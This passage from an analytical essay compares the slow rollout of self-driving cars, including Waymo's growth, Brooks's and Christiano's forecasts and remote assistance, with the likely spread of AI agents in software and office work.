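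Office work loses much of its advantage over driving when an AI agent acts on live systems, because some errors, such as leaking medical records, can't be undone the way a programmer can rewrite code that fails a test. Cummings contrasts a language model that may produce nonsense with a car that can kill, but this contrast fits a chatbot better than an agent with permission to delete data or operate equipment. A company can require a person to approve such actions. That person may become less attentive as errors become rarer, as drivers do with Autopilot, but unlike a driver, they have time to think before they act.

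Patel raised another objection to the analogy. Developers of self-driving cars spent many years on basic perception and on enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, whereas general models already have much of both. On this view, putting AI to work in a new field is more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of this the models can do without further work, and that they still have many gaps.

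The driving evidence partly supports each view. Gemini came close to human accuracy at recognising objects in odd poses, but Alpamayo, which builds on a vision-language model, planned to drive into obstacles it had detected. General models seem to have helped more with recognising unusual things than with responding to them correctly.

Some causes of delay in self-driving apply much less to software. One reader of Christiano's post noted that Tesla's model has to fit on a single low-power chip, while a model in a data centre can be far larger. Patel added that serving one more user costs much less than building one more car, and Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

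Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation also implies exceptions. If errors with serious consequences slow the cycle of use and improvement, AI should spread faster where errors have minor consequences and are easy to detect. They acknowledge that language models have made translation software almost trivial to build. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

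### Driverless service did arrive

In January 2024, after Cruise had lost its permits, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics of robotaxis as "ultimately validated". Waymo kept operating and now gives tens of thousands of driverless rides a day. Sceptics had been right to reject the early launch dates, but it was wrong to conclude in 2024 that dependable driverless service was out of reach.

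Brooks was right about the executives but too pessimistic about Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count it as a full achievement, because remote staff help the cars. He describes a Waymo car that tried three times to pass a delivery lorry outside his house with a long load sticking out of the back. The car eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote helper instructed it to.

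A Level 4 car may receive remote advice, so Brooks's objection is weak as a point about definition. It is stronger as a point about cost, because paying remote helpers reduces the saving from removing the driver. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving remains. Companies that use AI agents could face the same problem if people often have to check or rescue the agents.

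Christiano's revised forecast also turned out too optimistic. After losing his bet, he gave even odds that the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities by about the start of 2026. Brooks's scorecard for that date shows Waymo and Zoox in six cities between them. But Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, even though the company had to build and equip each one. An AI agent that became equally dependable could spread faster, because a company can copy software without building a car.
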